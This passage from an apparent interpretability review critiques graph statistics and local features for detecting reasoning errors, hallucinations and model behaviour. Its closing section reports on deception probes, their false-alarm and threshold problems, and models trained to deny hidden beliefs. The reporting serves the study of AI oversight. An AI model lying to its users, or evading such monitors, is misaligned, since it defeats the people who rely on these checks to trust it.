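Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment, in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), was designed to find mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. They replaced each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder that has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active for each token. They then built an attribution graph at the last token of every reasoning step, pruned it to the parts that supply about 80% of the influence on the output, and calculated a fixed list of statistics. Finally, they trained a boosted-tree classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

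The model worked on randomly generated Boolean and arithmetic expressions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For the generated expressions, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be a valid calculation that uses a wrong number.

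The table gives AUROC on a scale where guessing scores 50. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the mistakes.

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | CRV | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 80% |

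The arithmetic result is impressive, but the Boolean result is much less useful than its AUROC suggests because mistakes are so rare. About 20 in 10,000 Boolean steps are wrong, and to catch 19 of those errors, CRV would also flag roughly 7,900 correct steps. The Boolean test set also contains only about 50 mistakes, so by a standard formula the AUROC has a sampling error of around four points.

Most of the other methods used the model's output probabilities or the way its internal activity changed from layer to layer. The researchers also trained two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly. The probes scored between 53 and 56, barely better than guessing. On two of the three tasks, both probes worked best on the token embeddings, which represent the words of the step before the model has done any computation. Either the later activations contain almost no linear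 sign of a mistake, or the probes were a poor way to find one. A probe on the average activation over a step could easily miss a signal present at only one token, so CRV's large lead over the probes doesn't establish that graphs contain information that local activity lacks.

### What the ablation compares

Zhao and colleagues divided their statistics into three families and retrained the classifier on arithmetic without each family in turn.

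| Family removed | What it contains | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.47 |
| "Global" | Number of active features, number of nodes after pruning, probability of the top token, entropy of the output | 89.62 |
| Node | Average influence, average and maximum activation, number of features in each layer | 88.31 |
| Topological | Density, number of edges, edge weights, hubs, connected pieces, path lengths | 90.89 |

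They suggest that the state of key local features matters more on this task than the overall structure of the graph. But the family names are misleading. The "global" family includes the model's confidence in its next token, which isn't a property of the graph's wiring, while density and path length, which are whole-graph statistics in the ordinary sense, are in the topological family.

The node family isn't really local either, because it consists of averages, maxima and counts that don't identify particular features. Two graphs with entirely different features could have the same node statistics. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics are mostly aggregates. The ablation therefore compares summaries that describe the wiring with summaries that mostly don't, and does not show how either would compare with the activations of individual features.

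The families also overlap. The layer counts in the node family add up to the number of features left after pruning, so removing the "global" family doesn't remove that information from the classifier's input. The total number of nodes can also be calculated from the topological family. For example, a directed graph with 990 edges and a density of 0.1 has N(N − 1) = 990 / 0.1 = 9,900, so it has 100 nodes.

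When families of statistics overlap, removing one understates its importance. Suppose two statistics are exact copies and either one gives an AUROC of 90. Removing either leaves the score at 90, which would suggest that neither matters. In the CRV ablation, removing each of the three families in turn lowers the score by 2.9, 4.2 and 1.6 points, while the full classifier is 42.5 points better than guessing, so any two families evidently provide most of the signal.

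Zhao and colleagues report no results for a classifier trained on each family of statistics alone, so the topological statistics might score almost 90 without the others, or only 60. They also ran the ablation only on arithmetic.

The 1.6-point drop without topology is also small compared with the effect of changing the classifier, so it is weak evidence about which statistics matter. With all the statistics, logistic regression scored 89.5 on arithmetic, three points below boosted trees, but 73.8 on GSM8K, almost four points above them. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, scored 92.99 on arithmetic and only 61.71 on the Boolean task.

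### Mistakes or difficult steps

A classifier can predict mistakes by recognizing which steps are harder, without detecting that anything has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues made a comparison that is a useful test of this, although they used it to choose where to build the graph. They compared graphs from the end of each step with graphs from the end of the previous step, before the model had started the step in question.

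| Task | Graph from before the step | Graph from after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 68.66 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 85.95 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.32 | 70.17 |

On GSM8K, the earlier graph worked just as well. It can't contain a trace of a calculation the model hasn't performed yet, but it could reflect the difficulty of the next step, or perhaps that the model is already heading towards a mistake. On arithmetic, the later graph added 6.5 points. This gain best fits the idea of a visible error in the computation, but most of the arithmetic signal was present before the step began.

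The type of step may matter too. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label GSM8K steps and told it to mark restatements of the problem and introductory phrases as correct. If such steps made up 30% of the correct ones, a classifier that recognised them and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. A probe on the token embeddings should also be able to recognise them, but it scored only about 56. Such steps may be rare, or the probe may have been badly trained.

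Some evidence suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain CRV's results. The model's final accuracy on arithmetic fell from 95% with three operators to 53% with ten, but CRV still outperformed the other methods when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately. The number of operators therefore can't account for the whole result. However, steps within one expression also differ in difficulty, and the researchers did not match correct and incorrect steps by position, length or confidence.

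Position is a more serious problem when CRV is applied to computer code. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B wrote and used nearly the same statistics. Their AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 68.06 for Java and 72.21 for C++, while the best other methods scored between 51 and 59. To label the lines, they told GPT-4o to mark as wrong any line that violated the task and every line after it.

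Under this rule, line numbers alone could separate the right lines of a single program from the wrong ones, except for isolated syntax errors. Later lines also have more text before them, which makes their graphs larger. The researchers found that performance in Python rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, and attributed this to richer internal activity. Line position could produce the same trend, since it varies more in a longer program. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding the steps after the first mistake.

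Graph size alone may do much of the work in *CodeCircuit*. The number of active features differed between correct and incorrect lines by d = 0.498 standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This gives about 64 on the percentage scale for the feature count by itself, before the classifier uses any information about edges.

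Graph statistics can also vary with properties unrelated to mistakes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that they differ between layers where a probe reads a concept accurately and layers where it reads the concept poorly. Depth may explain part of that difference, because a graph traced back from a later layer covers more of the model.

### Weak transfer between tasks

CRV's statistics mostly failed to carry over from one kind of problem to another, as a general sign of faulty reasoning should. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the 62.55 of a method based only on output logits. The classifier trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37 on GSM8K, so it tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. The best transfer was from Boolean expressions to arithmetic, at 69.59, which was still worse than the best untrained method.

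Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks have different structural signs of error. This may be right, but a classifier that had learned the length or format of difficult steps would also fail to transfer, because those differ between tasks too. Training a classifier on all three tasks at once doesn't show which explanation is correct. The combined classifier scored 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, close to the specialised classifiers, but only 65.18 on Boolean expressions. It could have reached these scores by recognising the task and then applying a rule specific to it.

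Scores for transfer between programming languages ranged from 53 to 62, though He and colleagues describe the transfer as robust. A classifier trained on Python and tested on C++ scored 57.10, while one of the untrained methods scored 59.07. The programs solved equivalent tasks in different languages, so a structural sign of faulty logic had an unusually good chance of transferring.

A developer who wanted to use density or path length as a warning sign on a new task would first need labelled mistakes from that task, as with the attention-based scores.

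### Correcting a mistake through one feature

Zhao and colleagues also corrected two of the model's mistakes by changing its computation. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. CRV flagged this step, and the classifier's most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation. The researchers traced it to a single last-layer feature associated with multiplication. After they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

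In the other case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41. He et al. similarly corrected a bug in a binary search by suppressing one feature that they associated with greedy matching.

These corrections are evidence that particular features can cause particular mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the graph's structure explains those mistakes. Nobody changed the density or path lengths of a graph, and a high maximum activation was useful because it led the researchers to one component. Suppressing a feature that promotes multiplication would probably make the model less likely to multiply even when multiplying was correct. A better test would apply the same procedure to many flagged steps, report how often it worked, and compare it with suppressing other equally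 active features.

### Depth and density when retrieval fails

The clearest claim about the shape of the graph comes from research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a model with the question. Models still make mistakes when the documents contain the answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues studied these mistakes in Llama-3 8B in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), using three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. For each set, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones. They combined the influence of all the features at each token, so their graphs show how tokens affect one another.

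The graphs of correct answers had longer maximum paths, a higher average degree and a higher density than those of incorrect answers. Fewer of their groups of three nodes had no edges, and more had two nodes pointing to the third. Their highest PageRank was lower. PageRank measures a node's importance by how much importance flows into it from other nodes, so a low maximum means no single token dominates. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-3 8B. Guo and colleagues interpret it as deeper reasoning that draws on evidence more evenly.

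The six statistics are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a graph with N nodes and density D, the average degree is 2(N − 1)D, so for graphs of the same size, density and average degree differ only by a constant factor. Adding an edge raises the density and can never shorten the longest path. The PageRank scores in a graph add up to 1, so the highest score tends to fall as the number of nodes grows.

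Density also affects the three-node patterns. If edges appear at random between tokens in a fixed order, each with probability p, the share of triples with no edges is (1 − p)³ and the share with two nodes pointing to a third is p²(1 − p). Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the first share from 51% to 34% and raises the second from 3.2% to 6.3%. A difference in density alone could therefore produce the reported pattern in most of the six statistics, even if the edges were placed at random.

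The difference could simply reflect answer length. The model wrote out its reasoning, and an answer that stops early has fewer tokens and fewer steps to connect. In one of the paper's examples, the model names an actor and stops, although the correct answer is the character the actor plays. Guo and colleagues report no control for answer length or graph size, and show the averages in radar plots without effect sizes.

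Their detector was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. The detector is a graph neural network that receives each node's type and connections, each edge's weight, and the whole-graph statistics. They did not test it without the whole-graph statistics, so those statistics may have contributed little to its accuracy.

The researchers then tried to improve the model's answers by changing its attention. In the early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the documents. They also strengthened the link between question and answer in later layers. On 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers. This supports their more specific finding that mistakes involve too little early processing of the question. The experiment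 doesn't test whether the graph's depth or density matters, because it targeted certain routes and not the graph's overall shape.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in depth between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers that Gemma 3 4B gave to questions about images. The average path had 3.138 nodes for correct answers and 3.129 for hallucinations. Hallucinated answers relied slightly more on their most active feature, which is loosely consistent with the concentration that Guo and colleagues found.

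A classifier using five such statistics had an AUROC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 ± 0.05 on the same data instead of the expected 0.50, which gives an idea of the noise in such a small sample. The findings on depth may differ because combining several passages could require more steps than describing an image. They may also differ because Guo and colleagues measured the longest path, which is more sensitive to the size of a graph than the average path is.

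### Failures that do not form groups

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no clear groups when they looked for a few characteristic structures among the graphs of failures. They analysed 57 failures by the small model Qwen3-0.6B on tests of instruction following, coding and maths. For each, they found the token where the model first went wrong and an alternative that would have put it back on course. They then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the model, dividing it among earlier tokens and layers.

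The influence of the input tokens did not explain 23 of these failures, so the researchers studied those graphs in more detail. They grouped them by how the preference for the wrong token grew from layer to layer, which produced groups of 13, 7 and 3. They also grouped them by whether that preference came from the current position, the first token or the rest of the context. The two groupings agreed no more than chance (adjusted Rand index −0.004, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement), so knowing how the preference grew did not help identify its source.

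This result doesn't contradict the studies that found differences between correct and incorrect answers. Tan and colleagues examined only incorrect answers and tested whether they fall into distinct types. Incorrect answers could all be of one type and still differ, on average, from correct ones. The sample of 23 graphs is also too small to rule out distinct types of failure.

Tan and colleagues also built their graphs differently, using no transcoders and combining all of a token's activity in one layer into each node. Their groupings did not use density or path length. They also compared the wrong token with a correct alternative, which removes influences that support both equally. If a prompt's difficulty or length increases those shared influences, it would affect Zhao and Guo's graphs more than those of Tan and colleagues.

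Some patterns appeared in all 23 failures. For example, influence from the context was greatest in the middle layers, and the largest changes usually came in the last six to eight layers. But without correct answers for comparison, these patterns may just be how the model normally works. Guo and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers and found that correct ones had a larger share of their activity in the middle layers. Counting the active features in each layer would capture this difference without any information about edges.

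The most practical result came from a separate, local test on 60 failures, where masking an average of 1.7 input tokens was enough to change the model's wrong choice. But many of the maths failures remained unexplained, and Tan and colleagues think that explaining them may require tracing individual neurons.

### Baselines without a graph

In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) made the kind of comparison that the error detectors lack, but on a task other than detecting mistakes. They had GPT-2 small work out who received something in a sentence, altered the names in different ways, and trained classifiers to identify the alteration from the model's internals.

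They used patching to measure how much the original activation at each of 120 locations in the model restored the right answer. They connected locations whose effects rose and fell together across sentences, and kept each location's five strongest outgoing edges. This makes the number of edges nearly constant across graphs, so a classifier can't succeed by measuring density. They then compared classifiers given different descriptions of the same graphs with two baselines that used no graph. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

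| Information given to the classifier | Original comparison | Balanced comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counts from the text | 100% | 55% |
| Patching effect at each location, with no edges | 100% | 100% |
| Spectrum of the graph | 50% | 100% |
| Counts of three-node patterns | 76% | 100% |
| Patterns around each labelled node | 91% | 100% |
| Which edges are present, with their signs | 100% | 100% |

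In the original comparison, the spectrum was useless, while the identity of each edge gave a perfect score. Shuffling the edges reduced accuracy to about 51%. But this doesn't show that local information from the graph is needed, because counts from the text also gave a perfect score. The two alterations used the names different numbers of times. When the researchers chose two alterations with matching name counts, accuracy from the text counts dropped almost to chance, and every description of the graph, including the spectrum, gave a perfect score.

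The advantage of local information in the original comparison therefore depended on the task and the amount of data. The spectrum's accuracy rose from 50% to 91% in a single run with 500 sentences per alteration instead of 100. A difference in sentence length might have made the balanced comparison easy enough to produce perfect scores, since the paper's maps of patching effects show 11 token positions for one alteration and 10 for the other.

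In both comparisons, the list of patching effects without any edges did at least as well as the best description of the graph. When the classifier had to distinguish four sets of sentences, the patching effects scored 75.8% and the signed edges 75.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri conclude that the graph is a way of compressing the patching results and inspecting individual connections. For CRV, the corresponding baseline would be a classifier trained on the activations of individual transcoder features, which Zhao and colleagues had already calculated to build their graphs.

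## What a summary discards from the full wiring pattern

Evidence that a network's connections are informative does not establish that its whole-graph statistics are informative too. A complete list of edges could predict a model's behaviour very well even if the graph's density and modularity predicted nothing.

### Equal statistics, different functions

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each input connects to each hidden unit with a weight of +1. One hidden unit, Any, fires if at least one input is on, and the other, Both, fires only if both are on. The output fires if the total it receives from the hidden units is at least 1, so its behaviour depends on the weights of those connections.

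| Weight from Any | Weight from Both | Output with no, one or two inputs on | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0, 1, 0 | Exactly one input is on (XOR) |
| +1 | +1 | 0, 1, 1 | At least one input is on |
| −1 | +1 | 0, 0, 0 | Never fires |

All three networks have the same five nodes and six edges, so they have the same density and the same number of connections at each node. If we ignore signs, as many studies do, they also have the same modularity. But flipping the sign of one edge makes the XOR network compute a different function.

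Counting negative edges would distinguish XOR from the network in the second row, but not from the network that never fires, which also has one negative edge. Any and Both have identical incoming connections, so swapping their names turns XOR's signed graph into that of the network that never fires. No whole-graph statistic of the edges can therefore tell these two networks apart, even if it uses signs and directions. They can be distinguished only by their units' thresholds, which the graph omits.

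A summary can safely discard information that the question doesn't depend on. Talpir and Schneidman (2026) give an example in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*. Four neurons have 12 possible directed connections, which gives 4,096 possible wirings, 924 of them with exactly six connections. The researchers trained every wiring separately on each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs and recorded the share of functions that each wiring could learn perfectly.

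The number of connections alone poorly predicted how much a network could learn. Adding the number of 2-cycles (pairs of neurons connected in both directions) and 3-cycles (loops of three neurons) gave most of the predictive power of the full table of connections.

Whole-network statistics of the unweighted graph can't show which function a network has learned. The fully connected wiring could learn essentially all 65,536 functions by changing its weights, and these statistics would be the same for each one.

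Talpir and Schneidman also added 3-cycles to networks of 10 to 100 neurons. This improved accuracy compared with random networks of the same size and density, except in the largest and densest networks, which already had many 3-cycles. Networks with short routes from the inputs but no 3-cycles did poorly, so short paths don't explain the benefit. This intervention is unusually good evidence for a whole-graph statistic, but the result doesn't transfer directly to transformers, which have no cycles within a single pass.

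### A probe that reads every edge

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, by Yu Zheng and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that connectivity is informative in language models. They predicted perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, from the correlations between the model's neurons. By "neurons" they mean the individual numbers in the hidden state, the list that each layer passes to the next, rather than MLP neurons. GPT-2 has 768 of these per layer.

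For each of about 10,000 web texts, 256 to 1,024 tokens long, the researchers recorded how every neuron in a layer varied from token to token. They then calculated the correlation r between each pair. In GPT-2 this gives a table with 589,824 entries, about half of them duplicates because the correlation between i and j is the same in both directions. They flattened the table into one long list and trained a linear probe to predict the text's perplexity:

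predicted perplexity = sum over all entries of wᵢⱼrᵢⱼ,

where the probe learns a separate weight wᵢⱼ for every entry. They also trained a small neural network on the same list. The table below gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity between held-out texts that each probe explained.

| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, neural network | Correlations, linear | Correlations, neural network |
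|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

These impressive results don't show whether a global summary would work, because the probe receives every edge as a separate input, identified by the neurons it joins. Suppose that the correlations between neurons A and B, A and C, and B and C are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for one text and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for another. The average correlation is 0.37 for both texts, and any other statistic that ignores which neuron is which will also be the same for both. A probe that gives all its weight to the edge A–B would predict 0.9 for the first text and 0.1 for the second.

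The average correlation is the special case in which all the weights are equal. To test how much the probe depends on particular edges, researchers could shuffle the neurons' names separately for each text, which leaves every whole-graph statistic unchanged, and then retrain the probe. A summary might be enough if R² stayed near 0.85, but a large drop would mean that the information is in particular edges.

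Zheng and colleagues also removed the weaker correlations. Removing 90% of the edges barely affected the predictions, and with only 1% left, R² was still above 0.6. This suggests that a small part of the graph contains much of the useful information. But 1% of the edges in a GPT-2 layer is about 2,900 pairs of neurons, and the probe can use the identities of those pairs.

For models of up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers used a graph neural network on sparse graphs, with R² reaching 0.91. This probe combines information across the whole graph, but it learns a separate starting description for each neuron, so it too can identify particular neurons.

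### What would be a fair activation baseline

Zheng and colleagues conclude that neural topology contains much richer information than neural activation. That can't be literally true, because they calculated every correlation from the token-by-token activations, which must therefore contain at least as much information as the correlations.

The activation probes received much less information. The paper describes the activations as averages in a related experiment, and the perplexity baseline was probably an average over tokens too. If so, the GPT-2 comparison is between 768 averages and nearly 300,000 distinct correlations.

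Averaging also discards how much a neuron's activation varies. A neuron that alternates between +1 and −1 has the same average as one that stays at 0. If a token's loss depended on the square of that neuron's activation, the two cases would have very different perplexities, but the average would not show it. A correlation is an average of products of activations, so it can retain some of this information. The gap between the probes may therefore reflect the difference between averages and products more than the difference between neurons and their connections.

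A better baseline would apply a small neural network to the activations at each token, predict that token's loss, and average the predictions over the text. This uses no graph, and it matches how perplexity is calculated, as the exponential of the average loss per token. A simpler baseline would use each neuron's standard deviation along with its average. If either baseline predicted perplexity as well as the correlations do, the graph would be a convenient way to compress the activity but not evidence that connections matter.

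Text length needs a control too. Chance correlations are larger in shorter texts, so the correlations partly reflect text length. Models also often predict later tokens better because more context precedes them.

Correlations had a smaller advantage when the researchers predicted facts about the text's subject. For a place's location, GPT-2's correlations gave an R² of 0.57 with a linear probe and 0.65 with a neural network, compared with 0.51 and 0.57 for average activations. In the hallucination test, correlations improved accuracy by up to 9.73%, but the ordinary activation probe used only the last token. The models also read true and false answers that the researchers supplied, so the test did not involve hallucinations the models had produced.

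### Hub neurons

Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the neurons with the highest degree in the correlation graph. For each of two Qwen2.5 models, they found the top 50 in an average graph and checked how often the same neurons were hubs for individual texts. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs for every text.

Then they set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero and tested the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Setting random neurons to zero lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Choosing the neurons with the highest activations had a much larger effect, and choosing the hubs had the largest.

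| Qwen2.5 model | Fall in accuracy without the top 1% of hubs |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 45.4% |
| 1.5B | 57.5% |
| 3B | 61.6% |
| 7B | 66.6% |
| 14B | 69.8% |

These falls are probably relative to each model's starting score. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model that lost 69.8 percentage points would have to start at about 95% to end at that level. If all five models ended near 25%, the larger falls in the larger models would show only that they started with higher scores. For example, a drop from 80% to 25% is a relative fall of 69%, compared with 50% for a drop from 50% to 25%.

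The experiment is good evidence that a few neurons matter a lot. In the smallest model, 1% of a layer is only nine neurons. But degree is a property of a single neuron, and the researchers used the graph to find components, not to summarise the model. As with attention heads, the damage may come from losing the neurons' own contributions rather than their connections.

Stable hubs also can't explain the perplexity result by themselves. If the same neurons are hubs for every text, a list of them can't show which texts the model predicts badly. The probe must be using something that varies from text to text, such as the strength of particular correlations.

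A single token could create some of the hubs. If two unrelated neurons both jump to 100 on the first of 500 tokens and have a standard deviation of 1 over the rest, their correlation over the whole text is about 0.95. Recalculating the graphs without the first token would show whether this happens in practice.

Researchers can also find important neurons without building a graph of correlations. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons related to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the neurons in its model. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. Zheng and colleagues themselves changed neurons one at a time and found one that affected answers about science and engineering 3.57 times as much as answers about social science. To show that hubs are special, a study would need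 to compare them with neurons selected by a direct measure of importance, such as how much a small change to a neuron affects the loss.

### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

Even a perfect wiring diagram does not guarantee understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the researchers could check whether each method led to the right explanation.

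Jonas and Kording had the connections of all 3,510 transistors in a microprocessor, which was enough to simulate the chip perfectly as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. An earlier group had run a clustering algorithm on part of the wiring diagram and found several "types" of transistor, some of which matched real roles, such as storing the chip's state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording concluded that the clusters were far from explaining how it processes information.

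Local methods also failed. When the researchers removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Other removals stopped only one game, but those transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the reported examples was directly involved in setting it.

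The chip ran three games on the same wiring. The games differed only in the program held in memory, so no statistic of the wiring could show which one was running. Similarly, a language model uses the same weights to write a poem and to debug code, so a statistic of the weights alone can't show which it is doing.

The study shows that wiring can contain nearly everything needed to reproduce a system's behaviour while common ways of analysing the system, both global and local, miss the explanation. It is therefore not an argument for studying single components instead of the whole network. Jonas and Kording would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been doing only one operation, such as repeated addition. Interpretability researchers can design prompts that isolate one operation, although a model may still use other abilities to process them.

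### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

Detailed wiring has been much more useful in fruit fly research. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the pathways that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They knew which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, and whether it excites or inhibits, but not the neurons' electrical properties or the strength of individual synapses.

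Assuming that neurons of the same type share the same properties reduced the model's unknowns to 734 numbers. The model then learned to detect motion in videos, without any recordings of real neurons. The median prediction across 50 trained versions correctly identified whether a cell type responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types where the answer was known. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

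The researchers then removed information to see which details the predictions needed. Models given only which cell types connect to which predicted activity poorly, even though that information is a table of 64 by 64 entries, far more detailed than a density or a modularity score. Predicting the preference for light or dark required the signs of the connections, as the XOR example would suggest. Predicting which cells detect the direction of motion required the connections between individual cells, but not the number of synapses.

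Density did help to show how much the wiring constrained a network's activity, though not what that activity was. In a simulation with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, the researchers gave a new network the wiring of an existing one, without the connection strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between its neurons' activity and the original's was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present, but 0.38 when 80% were. A network with fewer connections has fewer unknown connection strengths.

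A network may still not need a particular wiring pattern to do the task. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared the real wiring with random wiring in the same fly model. When both networks started from scratch, their losses were nearly the same. The fly's wiring had a much lower loss after five training steps, 0.514 compared with 0.698, when both networks started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring.

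The fly's network was also slightly less active than the random one, but this difference did not hold when Dhiman replaced the random wiring with a null model that preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. This last comparison is less convincing than it looks because the null model used about 250,000 swaps, each moving two edges, which left at least two-thirds of the original edges in place. Dhiman also trained for no more than ten steps on one task. The results fit those of Lappalainen and colleagues if many wirings can learn to detect motion but only the real one helps predict what each of the fly's neurons does.

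### What the wiring leaves undetermined

The 50 fly models had the same measured wiring but did not all work the same way. In some, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others, it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. Every statistic of the measured wiring is identical across these models, so none of these statistics can be used to tell which direction T4c responds to in a given model.

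Lappalainen and colleagues found that the models with the correct direction had the lowest average task error, which offered a way to choose between models. But the differences were tiny: the average error was 5.297 for upward, 5.316 for downward and 5.357 for no direction. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* retrained such models and found that the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the real neurons.

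Recording a few neurons can help more. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one artificial network as a stand-in for a brain and gave a second network the same wiring, but not the same single-neuron properties, such as gains and biases. They trained the second network to match the activity of a small sample of neurons in the first. It could then predict the other neurons' activity well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The number of recordings it needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not the number of neurons.

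So the detailed wiring was necessary but not sufficient. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar did not test whether density or modularity could replace it, but a summary leaves open everything the full wiring leaves open, and also which of the wirings with the same summary value the network has. Researchers who reduce an open language model to a few graph statistics discard information that neuroscientists have to work hard to recover.

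### Summaries that keep each neuron's identity

A summary can also suggest the wrong conclusion about how a network behaves. Short paths between neurons might suggest that signals spread easily, but a path can be short even if its connections are too weak to carry a signal through. Graph analyses have found that the fly brain is a small-world network, with short paths between almost any two neurons. But when *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* used the wiring to model how activity would spread, it found small, largely independent circuits. In the model, stimulating one circuit had little effect on neurons outside it. Experiments that stimulate real neurons will have to test this prediction, since the model is simplified.

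A summary can sometimes predict neural activity better than the full wiring pattern. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* compressed a map of cortical wiring by giving each neuron a position in a space with few dimensions, so that neurons with similar connections were close together. A simple linear model using these positions explained 68% of the variation in how similar the neurons' activity was, compared with 56% for similarly simple models using the full wiring. Much of the detail may have been noise, or the simple models may have been unable to use it.

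This supports compression that keeps track of individual neurons. Describing a thousand neurons with three coordinates each takes 3,000 numbers, compared with a million for the full table of connections and a single number for a density or small-world index. The same approach could be tried on the GPT-2 correlations by training three probes, one on all the edges, one on a few coordinates for each neuron and one on a handful of whole-graph statistics, and comparing how well each predicts perplexity on new texts.

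## Network statistics and local features in safety claims

Developers want to know whether a model is lying, whether it will refuse a dangerous request and whether it contains a backdoor. Most evidence about lying and refusal comes from local features. The best-known result from whole-network statistics concerns backdoors in image classifiers.

### Linear probes for deception

A linear probe for deception computes a score as a weighted sum of a model's activations at one layer. The learned weights define a direction in activation space, and a high score means that the activations lie far along that direction.

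The standard deception probe comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They paired statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. A new response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from its training.

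A user also needs a threshold for flagging responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across responses, although the probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens. With a threshold based on averages, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

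As with rare reasoning errors, most alarms could be false. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then in a million responses the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

### When the kind of lie changes

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted to test detectors on models that learned to lie in training. Many such models may not really be lying, because they may have learned a false answer as a reflex. The researchers therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender.

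The table compares the median results of the Apollo probe with those of two other detectors. One is a probe that reads activations while the model answers "did you lie?". The other uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
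|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
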